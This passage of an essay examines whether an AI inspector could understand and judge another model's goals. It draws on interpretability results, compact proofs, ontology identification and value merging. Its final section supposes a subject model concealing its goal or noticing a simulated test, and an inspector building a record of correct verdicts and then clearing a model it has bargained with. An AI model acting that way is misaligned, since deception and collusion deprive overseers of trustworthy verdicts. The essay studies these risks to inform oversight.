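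Wilkenfeld measures compression with minimum description length, a method from statistics. It adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained, and the hypothesis with the smallest total is best. For a long string of alternating 0s and 1s, the hypothesis "they alternate, starting with 0" leaves nothing unexplained. For 22 scattered measurements, a simple curve with some error is usually better than a complicated curve that follows every fluctuation, because the complicated curve predicts new measurements badly. Wilkenfeld admits that, on this account, someone who cared only about those 22 points would understand them better with the complicated curve. An inspector cares mostly about inputs it has not seen, so it needs the simple curve.

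Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the link between understanding and compression, but they point out that a zip file compresses without explaining anything. They conclude that explanations are compressions of a particular kind. Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which someone shortens a proof by noticing that some of its symbols happen to repeat. He replies that understanding belongs to people, who would hardly ever store a proof that way. He sees his view's dependence on how people process information as an advantage.

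That reply doesn't work when the reader is a machine, which might well store a proof that way. A better reply is that a zip file saves space but no work, since a reader who wants to answer a question about a zipped novel still has to unpack the file and read the novel. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper on the same subject, suggests that a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together is also missing. It combines Wilkenfeld's view with the idea that understanding involves such a grasp.

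Two of Wilkenfeld's other cases apply more directly to machines. In reply to the objection that people with excellent memories may have no need to understand anything, he says they can store something in both forms, as he does with the multiplication table, which he knows by heart and can also derive from addition. The other case is a scientist who knows only which button starts a prediction program. Wilkenfeld thinks this scientist doesn't understand much. An inspector that can only rerun a copy of the subject model is in a similar position.

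### A network that adds on a circle

A well-studied small network shows what a useful compressed account looks like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

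A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits. If the answers were random, they almost certainly could not be recorded in far fewer bits. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the rest, as a memorised table would. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

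Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this:

1. The network places each number on a circle. It represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. It combines the two numbers with trigonometric identities such as cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). For the right answer, *a*+*b*−*c* is 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1.
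4. It adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would not separate the answers very well. For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. However, 45 scores −0.99 with *k* = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. A formula using only those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million numbers the network outputs across all pairs.

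The account is short because the same few waves serve the whole table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes this point but notes that a network need not follow the formula literally. The larger the modulus, the shorter the account is relative to the table. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that the number of frequencies in most of the networks they trained grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus quadruples the table but adds only a few frequencies.

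There was a gap in the original account, though. Nanda and colleagues identified what went into the network's MLP layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Anyone who wanted to check that step had to run every pair, so for this part of the network the account was no shorter than the table. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a related set of networks that add modulo 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral:

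∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the integral runs over a full turn, from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly the right score. With this explanation, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the layer's error from the weights, without running all the pairs.

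### What a shorter account can guarantee

Yip and colleagues took their measure of understanding from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it performs well, and that better understanding should make the proof shorter.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the team could run every one and compare the result with what a shorter proof can guarantee. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to most.

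A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. Wherever the program leaves out a detail of the model, it has to assume that the detail lowers accuracy as much as it could.

The researchers tried 102 strategies. The table gives four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

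| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Run only simple inputs, with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper estimates for two parts of the model | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28.3% |

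The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 7, 30. If a model gives the right answer for simpler inputs in which only 12s or only 7s accompany the 50 and the final 30, it must also give the right answer for the original input. This reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million, but the accuracy it proves is almost five percentage points below the model's actual accuracy, because it can't confirm the model's correct answers on about 770,000 inputs.

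The quality of the explanation also affected how much accuracy the proofs guaranteed. Some of the shorter proofs assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. This is nearly true of all the models, but truer of some than others. Among proofs of the same type, those for the models that best fitted the assumption guaranteed the highest accuracy.

These results support the counterargument in one respect. The shorter proofs needed knowledge of how the models work, and without it their guarantees were often worthless. But the results also show that compression has a drawback even in a tiny model that people understand well.

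The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The table that determines attention is a product of several smaller tables. The researchers could approximate each smaller table closely, but they couldn't explain why the small errors didn't add up when the tables were multiplied. They therefore had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This gave a bound far larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. Similarly, if a hundred numbers are each off by 1 in an unknown direction, their sum could be off by 100, though it will typically be off by about 10.

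Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-interpretable reason why such errors stay small. There may be no short reason for a machine either. An inspector would then have to do the long calculation or assume that the errors don't combine into a large one, and no choice of concepts would avoid this. ARC, which funded the project, makes that assumption in its estimator, which gives a reasonable guess rather than the certainty of a proof.

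### Proofs that refer to unnamed features

People had to design these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more general procedure based on crosscoders. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. In principle, anyone with a crosscoder for a model could turn the crosscoder into a proof about that model.

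The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If ε(ℓ) is a limit on the difference between the real activations at layer ℓ and the crosscoder's version of them, then

ε(ℓ) = *K*(ℓ) · ε(ℓ−1) + new error at layer ℓ

Here *K*(ℓ) is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. A proof is short if the effect of each feature can be calculated separately and the results added up, but a neuron may respond to two features together in a way that it doesn't respond to either alone.

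For current crosscoders, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything about a whole model, although the method gives meaningful limits within a single MLP layer. Long chains of layers are difficult because each layer can multiply the error by *K*. If each of ten layers could double the error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10.

The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, using a small model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature strength there. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the layer they tested, they preserved 63% of the performance that the full set of features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Researchers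 can therefore partly choose the form of a compressed account, and can train for one that is easier to reason about.

This proof identifies features only by their numbers in the list and their effects on each layer, without using labels. The argument that every reader needs a compressed account therefore does not show that every reader needs human concepts.

### The same facts in two languages

A theorem from the 1960s limits how much difference the choice of concepts can make to the length of a description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language. But for any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

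K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*

To prove it, we write a translator in language A that runs any program in language B. Placing the translator in front of the shortest B program for *x* gives an A program that prints *x*. The constant is the length of the translator, which doesn't depend on *x*. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a fixed amount, a result called the invariance theorem. Wilkenfeld relies on a similar result about minimum description length when he says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive and the data are rich enough.

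For modular addition, the translator is small. An account of the network in a language without trigonometry would have to start by explaining how to calculate a cosine, which takes a few lines. The same lines work for every frequency and modulus.

People can write programs, so their language is general-purpose, and by the theorem a machine's concepts can shorten descriptions by at most a constant compared with that language. But the constant can be very large. Suppose an inspector describes a subject model's goal with ten features from the imaginary dictionary of 32,768 entries. The ten entry numbers take up only 150 bits, but a reader also needs the dictionary, which takes up about 268 megabytes if each entry is a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers.

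A machine can easily store a dictionary of this size, after which every further description is short, but a person cannot learn it. Under the theorem, description lengths for the two readers differ by at most a constant, but in this example that constant accounts for the whole difference between them. The theorem is informative about objects much larger than the translator, and a statement about a model's goal is likely to be much smaller.

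The theorem also compares only the lengths of descriptions. It sets no limit on how long a translated program takes to run, and no method can find the shortest program for every object. So the theorem doesn't show that people could translate a machine's account in practice, or that they would understand the result.

### The reader's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on who will use it. One reason is that readers start with different concepts and expectations, and find different kinds of explanation easy. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accounts for this in its measure of length, |E|_B, which is the number of bits that an explanation E needs given a background theory B. A description of the adding network in terms of five frequencies is short for someone who knows trigonometry, but longer for someone who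 doesn't, because it also has to explain the trigonometry.

They think this also rules out interpreting a network without any assumptions. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but its users assume that the model stores features as directions and uses only a few at a time. Such assumptions can be wrong, but a method without any could not choose among the countless ways of dividing up the activations.

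The same would be true of a machine inspector, which weakens premise (4). A machine can receive the subject model's variables as they are, but it needs assumptions from its own design and training to draw conclusions from them. So the premise should be that a machine's assumptions might suit the subject model better than ours do. Experiments like those on shared concepts can test this, but their results so far are mixed.

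Explanations also vary because readers want them for different purposes. A rough account is enough for an engineer who wants to steer a model, but a regulator who wants a guarantee needs a precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that readers must also decide what counts as precision. Explaining 99.9% of the variance in a model's behaviour would satisfy many scientists, but the remaining 0.1% could contain the one act an auditor is looking for, as with Dennett's Ella.

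Readers with different purposes can therefore compress the same model in different ways without either being wrong. But not all disagreements come from different purposes. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a case where two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed explanations of the same model that both looked valid but were inconsistent with each other. For modular addition, earlier researchers had described algorithms that looked quite different, but McCracken and colleagues argue that, at a higher level of description, these are versions of a single algorithm.

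Two AIs inspecting each other could run into the same problem, with each rejecting the other's short account. Compact proofs may offer one way to settle the disagreement, since both AIs could check which account guarantees more for the same amount of calculation. At present this would work only for very small models.

### Accounts too long for people

Even if a compressed account of a large model exists, it may still be too long for a person to keep in mind. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, or around a paragraph. The model would have to be compressed about a billion times. If that were possible, they argue, it might suggest that the model didn't need to be so large.

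They also argue that compression loses edge cases, where the risks often are. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. People have similar trouble explaining themselves. A driver who picks one parking space over the next usually can't say why, because the choice depended on too many small factors.

The argument about size is convincing for an account of everything a model does, but an account of its goals could be much shorter. AlphaZero's weights would not fit into a paragraph, but "it is trying to win" does, and knowing this helps people predict a great deal. Hendrycks and Hiscott might not disagree, because they criticize attempts to explain models neuron by neuron. They recommend studying broader patterns of activity, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules.

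Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Knowing that AlphaZero's goal is to win isn't enough to predict which sacrifice it will make, and a short statement of an AI agent's goal might similarly leave out the unusual situation in which the agent would do harm. Gross and colleagues found something like this in a much simpler setting, where their shorter proofs covered typical inputs well but failed to cover hundreds of thousands of others.

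A machine inspector's most plausible advantage over a person is enough memory to use a longer account. If the best summary of a model's goals took up a gigabyte and included thousands of exceptions, no person could hold it in mind, but a machine could search it in seconds. The summary would still be compressed, because it would be thousands of times smaller than the weights and vastly smaller than a list of all the model's responses. The machine would have this advantage even if people could learn every concept in the summary, because they couldn't consider all the material at once.

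We do not know whether goals need a summary that long. People can also use long accounts, for instance by dividing them among a team or searching them by computer. No single person understands every part of a large aircraft, but engineers can still find out why one crashed. Dividing an account works best when each part makes sense separately, so a summary with thousands of interacting exceptions might be harder to divide.

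### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics now has an example of an account that no person could read in full. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis states that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of numbers, all lie on one line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

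Nobody had to understand the proof to check it, because a checker only needs to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI could in principle provide the same kind of evidence about another AI, and people could rely on the result without following the reasoning.

Even the proof needs compression. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but they checked them one at a time, and there are infinitely many. Although its seventeen million lines are a lot for a person to read, the proof covers every zero in a finite number of steps.

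A machine's first account can be much longer than it needs to be. Five days after the proof's original release, a version appeared with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as many as the original. Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer that this version was correct too, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If an inspector produced a gigabyte of reasons for distrusting a model, it would be worth asking for a shorter version before concluding that people could never follow the reasoning.

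Checking a model's goals differs from checking the proof in another way. People did not have to read the proof, but they had to understand what it proved. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning without needing a proof. Nobody has written "this model has no hostile goals" in a form that a checker could use.

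## Whose concepts a verdict about goals must use

Whether a goal is hostile depends on the values of whoever is judging it. A model whose goal is to cover farmland in solar panels threatens farmers, but it might make a good partner for an AI that needs electricity. An inspector that has identified a model's goal must therefore still work out how that goal affects the things the inspector values, which are defined in its own ontology, or set of variables. So even an inspector that avoids human concepts has to translate the goal into its own ontology at some point, though that ontology need not be a human one.

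### Three futures and a fourth

Suppose an inspector can either cooperate with a subject model or refuse. Cooperating would let the model choose one of three futures. The inspector has found an unnamed quantity inside the model, and interventions have shown that the model picks whichever future scores highest on it. If the inspector refuses, it gets a result it values at 4.

| Future | Subject model's score | Inspector's value |
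|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 2 | 6 |

The subject model would choose the first future, which it scores at 9 but the inspector values at only 1. The inspector should therefore refuse, and it can decide this from those two scores alone, without knowing what the quantity means.

There might also be a fourth future, which the inspector values at 10 but nobody has scored. Cooperation is worth 10 to the inspector if this future's score is above 9, and still worth 1 if it is below 9. The inspector could get the score by showing this future to the subject model, but a serious agreement covers too many futures to do that for each one, so the inspector needs a rule that predicts the scores.

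Suppose the first three futures contain nine, five and two new factories, and each factory has its own power station. Counting factories predicts all three scores, and so does counting power stations. The fourth future has 12 power stations and no factories, so one rule predicts a score of 12 and the other a score of 0. If the inspector gives the power-station rule a probability of *p*, cooperation is worth

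10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

which is more than 4 if *p* is above one-third. The inspector can therefore act on a rule it is unsure of. But each rule is a compressed account of the subject model's goal, and the inspector can apply it only if its own ontology has some variable for factories or power stations.

Researchers have built a simple version of such a rule. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that probes on a language model's activations could predict how the model ranked outcomes, and did so more accurately in larger models. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to score each task, and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with those tasks' scores, and at 0.83 when the researchers left the whole topic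 out of training. Steering the model along the probe's direction could move its chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%.

The probe's scores depended on the role the model was playing. In the model's usual role, harmful tasks scored well below harmless ones, but they scored higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. An inspector that had recorded the scores in only one role would have made wrong predictions about the other.

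A score can also predict a model's choices but little else that the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven models, and the scores predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a high-scoring outcome to work done for a low-scoring one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. A direct appeal for effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. So the inspector in the example needs evidence that the subject model follows the quantity when it acts, not only when someone asks it to compare futures.

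### When an agent's model of the world is replaced

The ontology identification problem is how to connect a goal to the right things in an agent's model of the world without knowing in advance what form that model will take. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates it with an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. But they may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may be right and still be unable to find carbon in the AI's internal model. An inspector has the second difficulty whenever it reads a model it didn't build.

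de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its own model of the world. Suppose the old model has a set of states O₀, and the agent's utility function *U* gives each of them a number. The agent then adopts a better model with different states, O₁. *U* says nothing about these, so the agent can't use it to plan. de Blanc's solution is to find a map φ from the new states to the old ones and score each new state by the old state it corresponds to:

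new utility of *s* = *U*(φ(*s*))

The map may spread a new state over several old ones, with a probability for each. De Blanc chooses it together with a second map, from the old states to the new. The two maps are good if each model can stand in for the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, it should nearly match the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

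de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

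The result would be less clear if the goal had been to stand on the second square. The same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. The old goal doesn't settle whether the middle square should count, because the agent had never thought of a corridor with a middle square.

An inspector could use the same method, with the subject model's states as O₀ and its own as O₁. It could then score the fourth future by finding which of the subject model's states that future corresponds to. But de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models of the world. It also requires both models to have the same actions and observations, and two AIs may have quite different sensors. A change in the number of squares may also be one of the easier cases. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University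 of Tartu, argues that the name covers many problems of different difficulty, and that changes in the level of detail are only one group of them.

In one of Arbital's two examples of what can go wrong, the diamond-making AI can consider only universes built from simple, indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating everything it observes. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the computer. An inspector could correctly report that this AI's goal was to make diamonds and still be unable to predict what it would do.

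In the other example, the AI accepts nuclear physics, finds that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons, and must decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. Learning more about neurons doesn't answer that question, because the answer depends partly on values. An inspector that translates another agent's goal will meet cases like these, and in some of them the subject model won't have an answer yet either.

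A commenter on the entry objects that these difficulties arise only for an agent whose programmers wrote its goal into a fixed model of the world. An agent that had learned from experience what diamond is could presumably use the same ability to recognise diamond after its model of physics changed. This seems right about the agent, and today's AI systems do learn their concepts. But it doesn't much help the inspector, who would have to predict how the subject model's learning would extend its concept to new cases.

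### What a goal refers to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a broader difficulty. People care about things they infer, such as whether other people are happy, rather than about the light reaching their eyes. They want others to actually be happy, including people they will never meet. Their values therefore depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, and some of these variables may not correspond to anything real, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

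The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and to define "correspond". An AI trying to help people will make their mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may not contain the things they value.

An inspector that only has to decide whether to cooperate has an easier task. As Wentworth points out, an agent's actions depend on its estimates of its latent variables. The inspector can therefore predict how a believer in ghosts will act without deciding what would make a ghost happy. It needs to know what the believer takes as signs of a happy ghost, perhaps candles and quiet rooms, and it can describe these in its own terms.

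This works only while the belief lasts. If a subject model learns that the thing it wants doesn't exist, it has to attach its goal to something else, as de Blanc's agent does. An inspector considering a long-term agreement would need to predict what that would be, and a record of the model's behavior before the discovery might not help.

### Merging two sets of values

Dai's proposal that AIs could cooperate by merging requires more than a prediction of what the other side will do, because the merged agent has to pursue both sets of values. *Value handshakes* describes superintelligences that avoid a war by merging into one agent, which gives each side's values a weight in proportion to its strength, or to its chance of winning. In the usual formula, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum,

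*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two utility functions and the weights add up to 1.

In the example with three futures, equal weights give totals of 5, 6.5 and 4, so the merged agent chooses the second future. It switches to the first once the subject model's weight passes 7/11, or about 0.64. A subject model with a 60% chance of winning a war would get the second future, and one with a 70% chance would get the first.

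These numbers assume that the two scales are comparable. If the subject model's scores were 90, 50 and 20, its preferences would be the same, but equal weights would select the first future. The two sides therefore have to agree on scales as well as weights. They also need outcomes that both can score, because the sum can't be calculated for the fourth future until someone knows how the subject model would score it.

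The formula also assumes that the two sides have the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) traces the weighted sum to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if two parties agree on how likely each outcome is, any plan that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that this fails when the parties' beliefs differ.

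In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but no robot that maximises a sum of their values with fixed weights can carry it out, because the weights have to change with what the robot sees. The robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to its observations. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

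This more general version can avoid the translation. The merged agent evaluates every plan twice, once in each party's model of the world, so each party can have its own set of states as well as its own beliefs. The parties need to share only actions, observations and time steps, and nobody has to match the states in one model to those in the other. For example, a believer in ghosts could merge with a sceptic, and the believer's share of the weight would shrink if the sceptic's predictions kept turning out better.

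But Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs, and call this assumption critical. For two AIs, this means each must read the other's beliefs, which may be about states that only one of them has variables for. The objection about exchanging MRI scans applies to beliefs as much as to goals.

Some commitments may not fit into a sum. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI designed to let people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that was not designed this way.

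### When people rely on the verdict

So far, the values of 1, 8 and 6 have been the inspector's own. If the inspector works for people, those numbers should reflect what people value. It could show people the futures and ask for a ranking, but Wentworth describes how this can fail. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, and in one of them a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person may not notice unless the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves. The AI may then conclude that people don't mind genocide as long as it stays out of the news. Some wordless methods would have people judge outcomes instead of goals. This is safe only if the inspector knows which details to show them, which requires knowing something about human concepts.

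People must also decide whether to act on the verdict. If the inspector advises against deploying a model, the model's developers can trust that advice or ask for a reason they can check. The reason would have to be in terms the developers understand, however the inspector reached its conclusion.

Such a reason may take too long to find. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explanation as a search. An explainer with *N* concepts shares *K* of them with a listener, but doesn't know which. It goes through its concepts until it reaches a shared one, from which it can build a path to the new idea. If every concept is connected to every other, the search takes an average of

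*N* / (*K* + 1)

steps. For an inspector with 32,768 concepts, that is 32 steps if it shares 1,023 of them with the listener and 1,024 steps if it shares only 31. The model is generous, because it assumes that both sides are honest and that the listener accepts any chain of ideas, however long. Even so, two parties who don't know how much they share may reasonably give up before they find a connection. All that remains is for the listener to trust the explainer.

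A good track record may justify accepting a verdict without an explanation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not they can follow how it works. Scientists trust a microscope because its makers built and calibrated it by the laws of optics, and because trained observers can check one another's reports of what they see through it. If an inspector has judged 300 randomly chosen cases and been right every time, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than about 1% of such cases. Insisting on an explanation could mean rejecting this inspector in favour of a person who explains every verdict clearly but is wrong much more often.

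Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough, however. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network is. For Durán, reliability also has to come from sound methods and scrutiny by experts. But to object to this network, a critic has to know that it judges people by their faces. If an inspector relied on an equally bad sign of hostility and nobody could say what the sign was, critics wouldn't know what to object to.

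A track record also applies only to cases like those it came from. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes this point about medicine, where a system might be more reliable than doctors for the population at large but not for patients with a particular disease. The models an inspector examines change with every release, and the inspector changes when its developers update it. A record of 300 correct verdicts on last year's models may be weak evidence that the inspector will be right about a new model trained differently.

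Someone also has to establish that the 300 verdicts were right. If a model concealed its goal from everyone, a verdict of "safe" would be recorded as correct. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) expect errors like this even if the AIs that do safety research are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it, so mistakes can go unnoticed and add up to a convincing but wrong assessment. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about experimental work, which is easier to evaluate, than about work that resembles philosophy. Deciding what a strange goal would mean for people probably requires both kinds of work.

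If the inspector may have goals of its own, its record is even weaker evidence that its next verdict is right. It could give 300 correct verdicts to earn trust, then clear a model it has made a bargain with, as in Yudkowsky's story of the AIs that want paperclips and staples. According to a 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers lose a great deal of useful work if they can't trust their best tools, but tools they wrongly trust can sabotage the work without anyone noticing.

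Developers can sometimes avoid the choice, because a verdict of "hostile" may come with a demonstration. The inspector could describe a situation in which the subject model would shut down a hospital's power supply, and the developers could simulate that situation and watch what the model does. They would not have to trust the inspector or know what the unnamed quantity was, though the test could fail if the model realised that the hospital wasn't real. The inspector may also fail to find a good demonstration. *AuditBench* (2026), which tested AI agents as investigators on a set of models with hidden behaviours, found that the agents sometimes failed to form a hypothesis from relevant evidence their tools had uncovered.

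A verdict of "safe" is much harder to support in this way, because it covers every future the subject model might choose, so no single demonstration can confirm it. The inspector would have to give the developers its rule for predicting the quantity, in terms they could apply to futures the inspector had not considered. If it can't, the developers can rely only on its track record.
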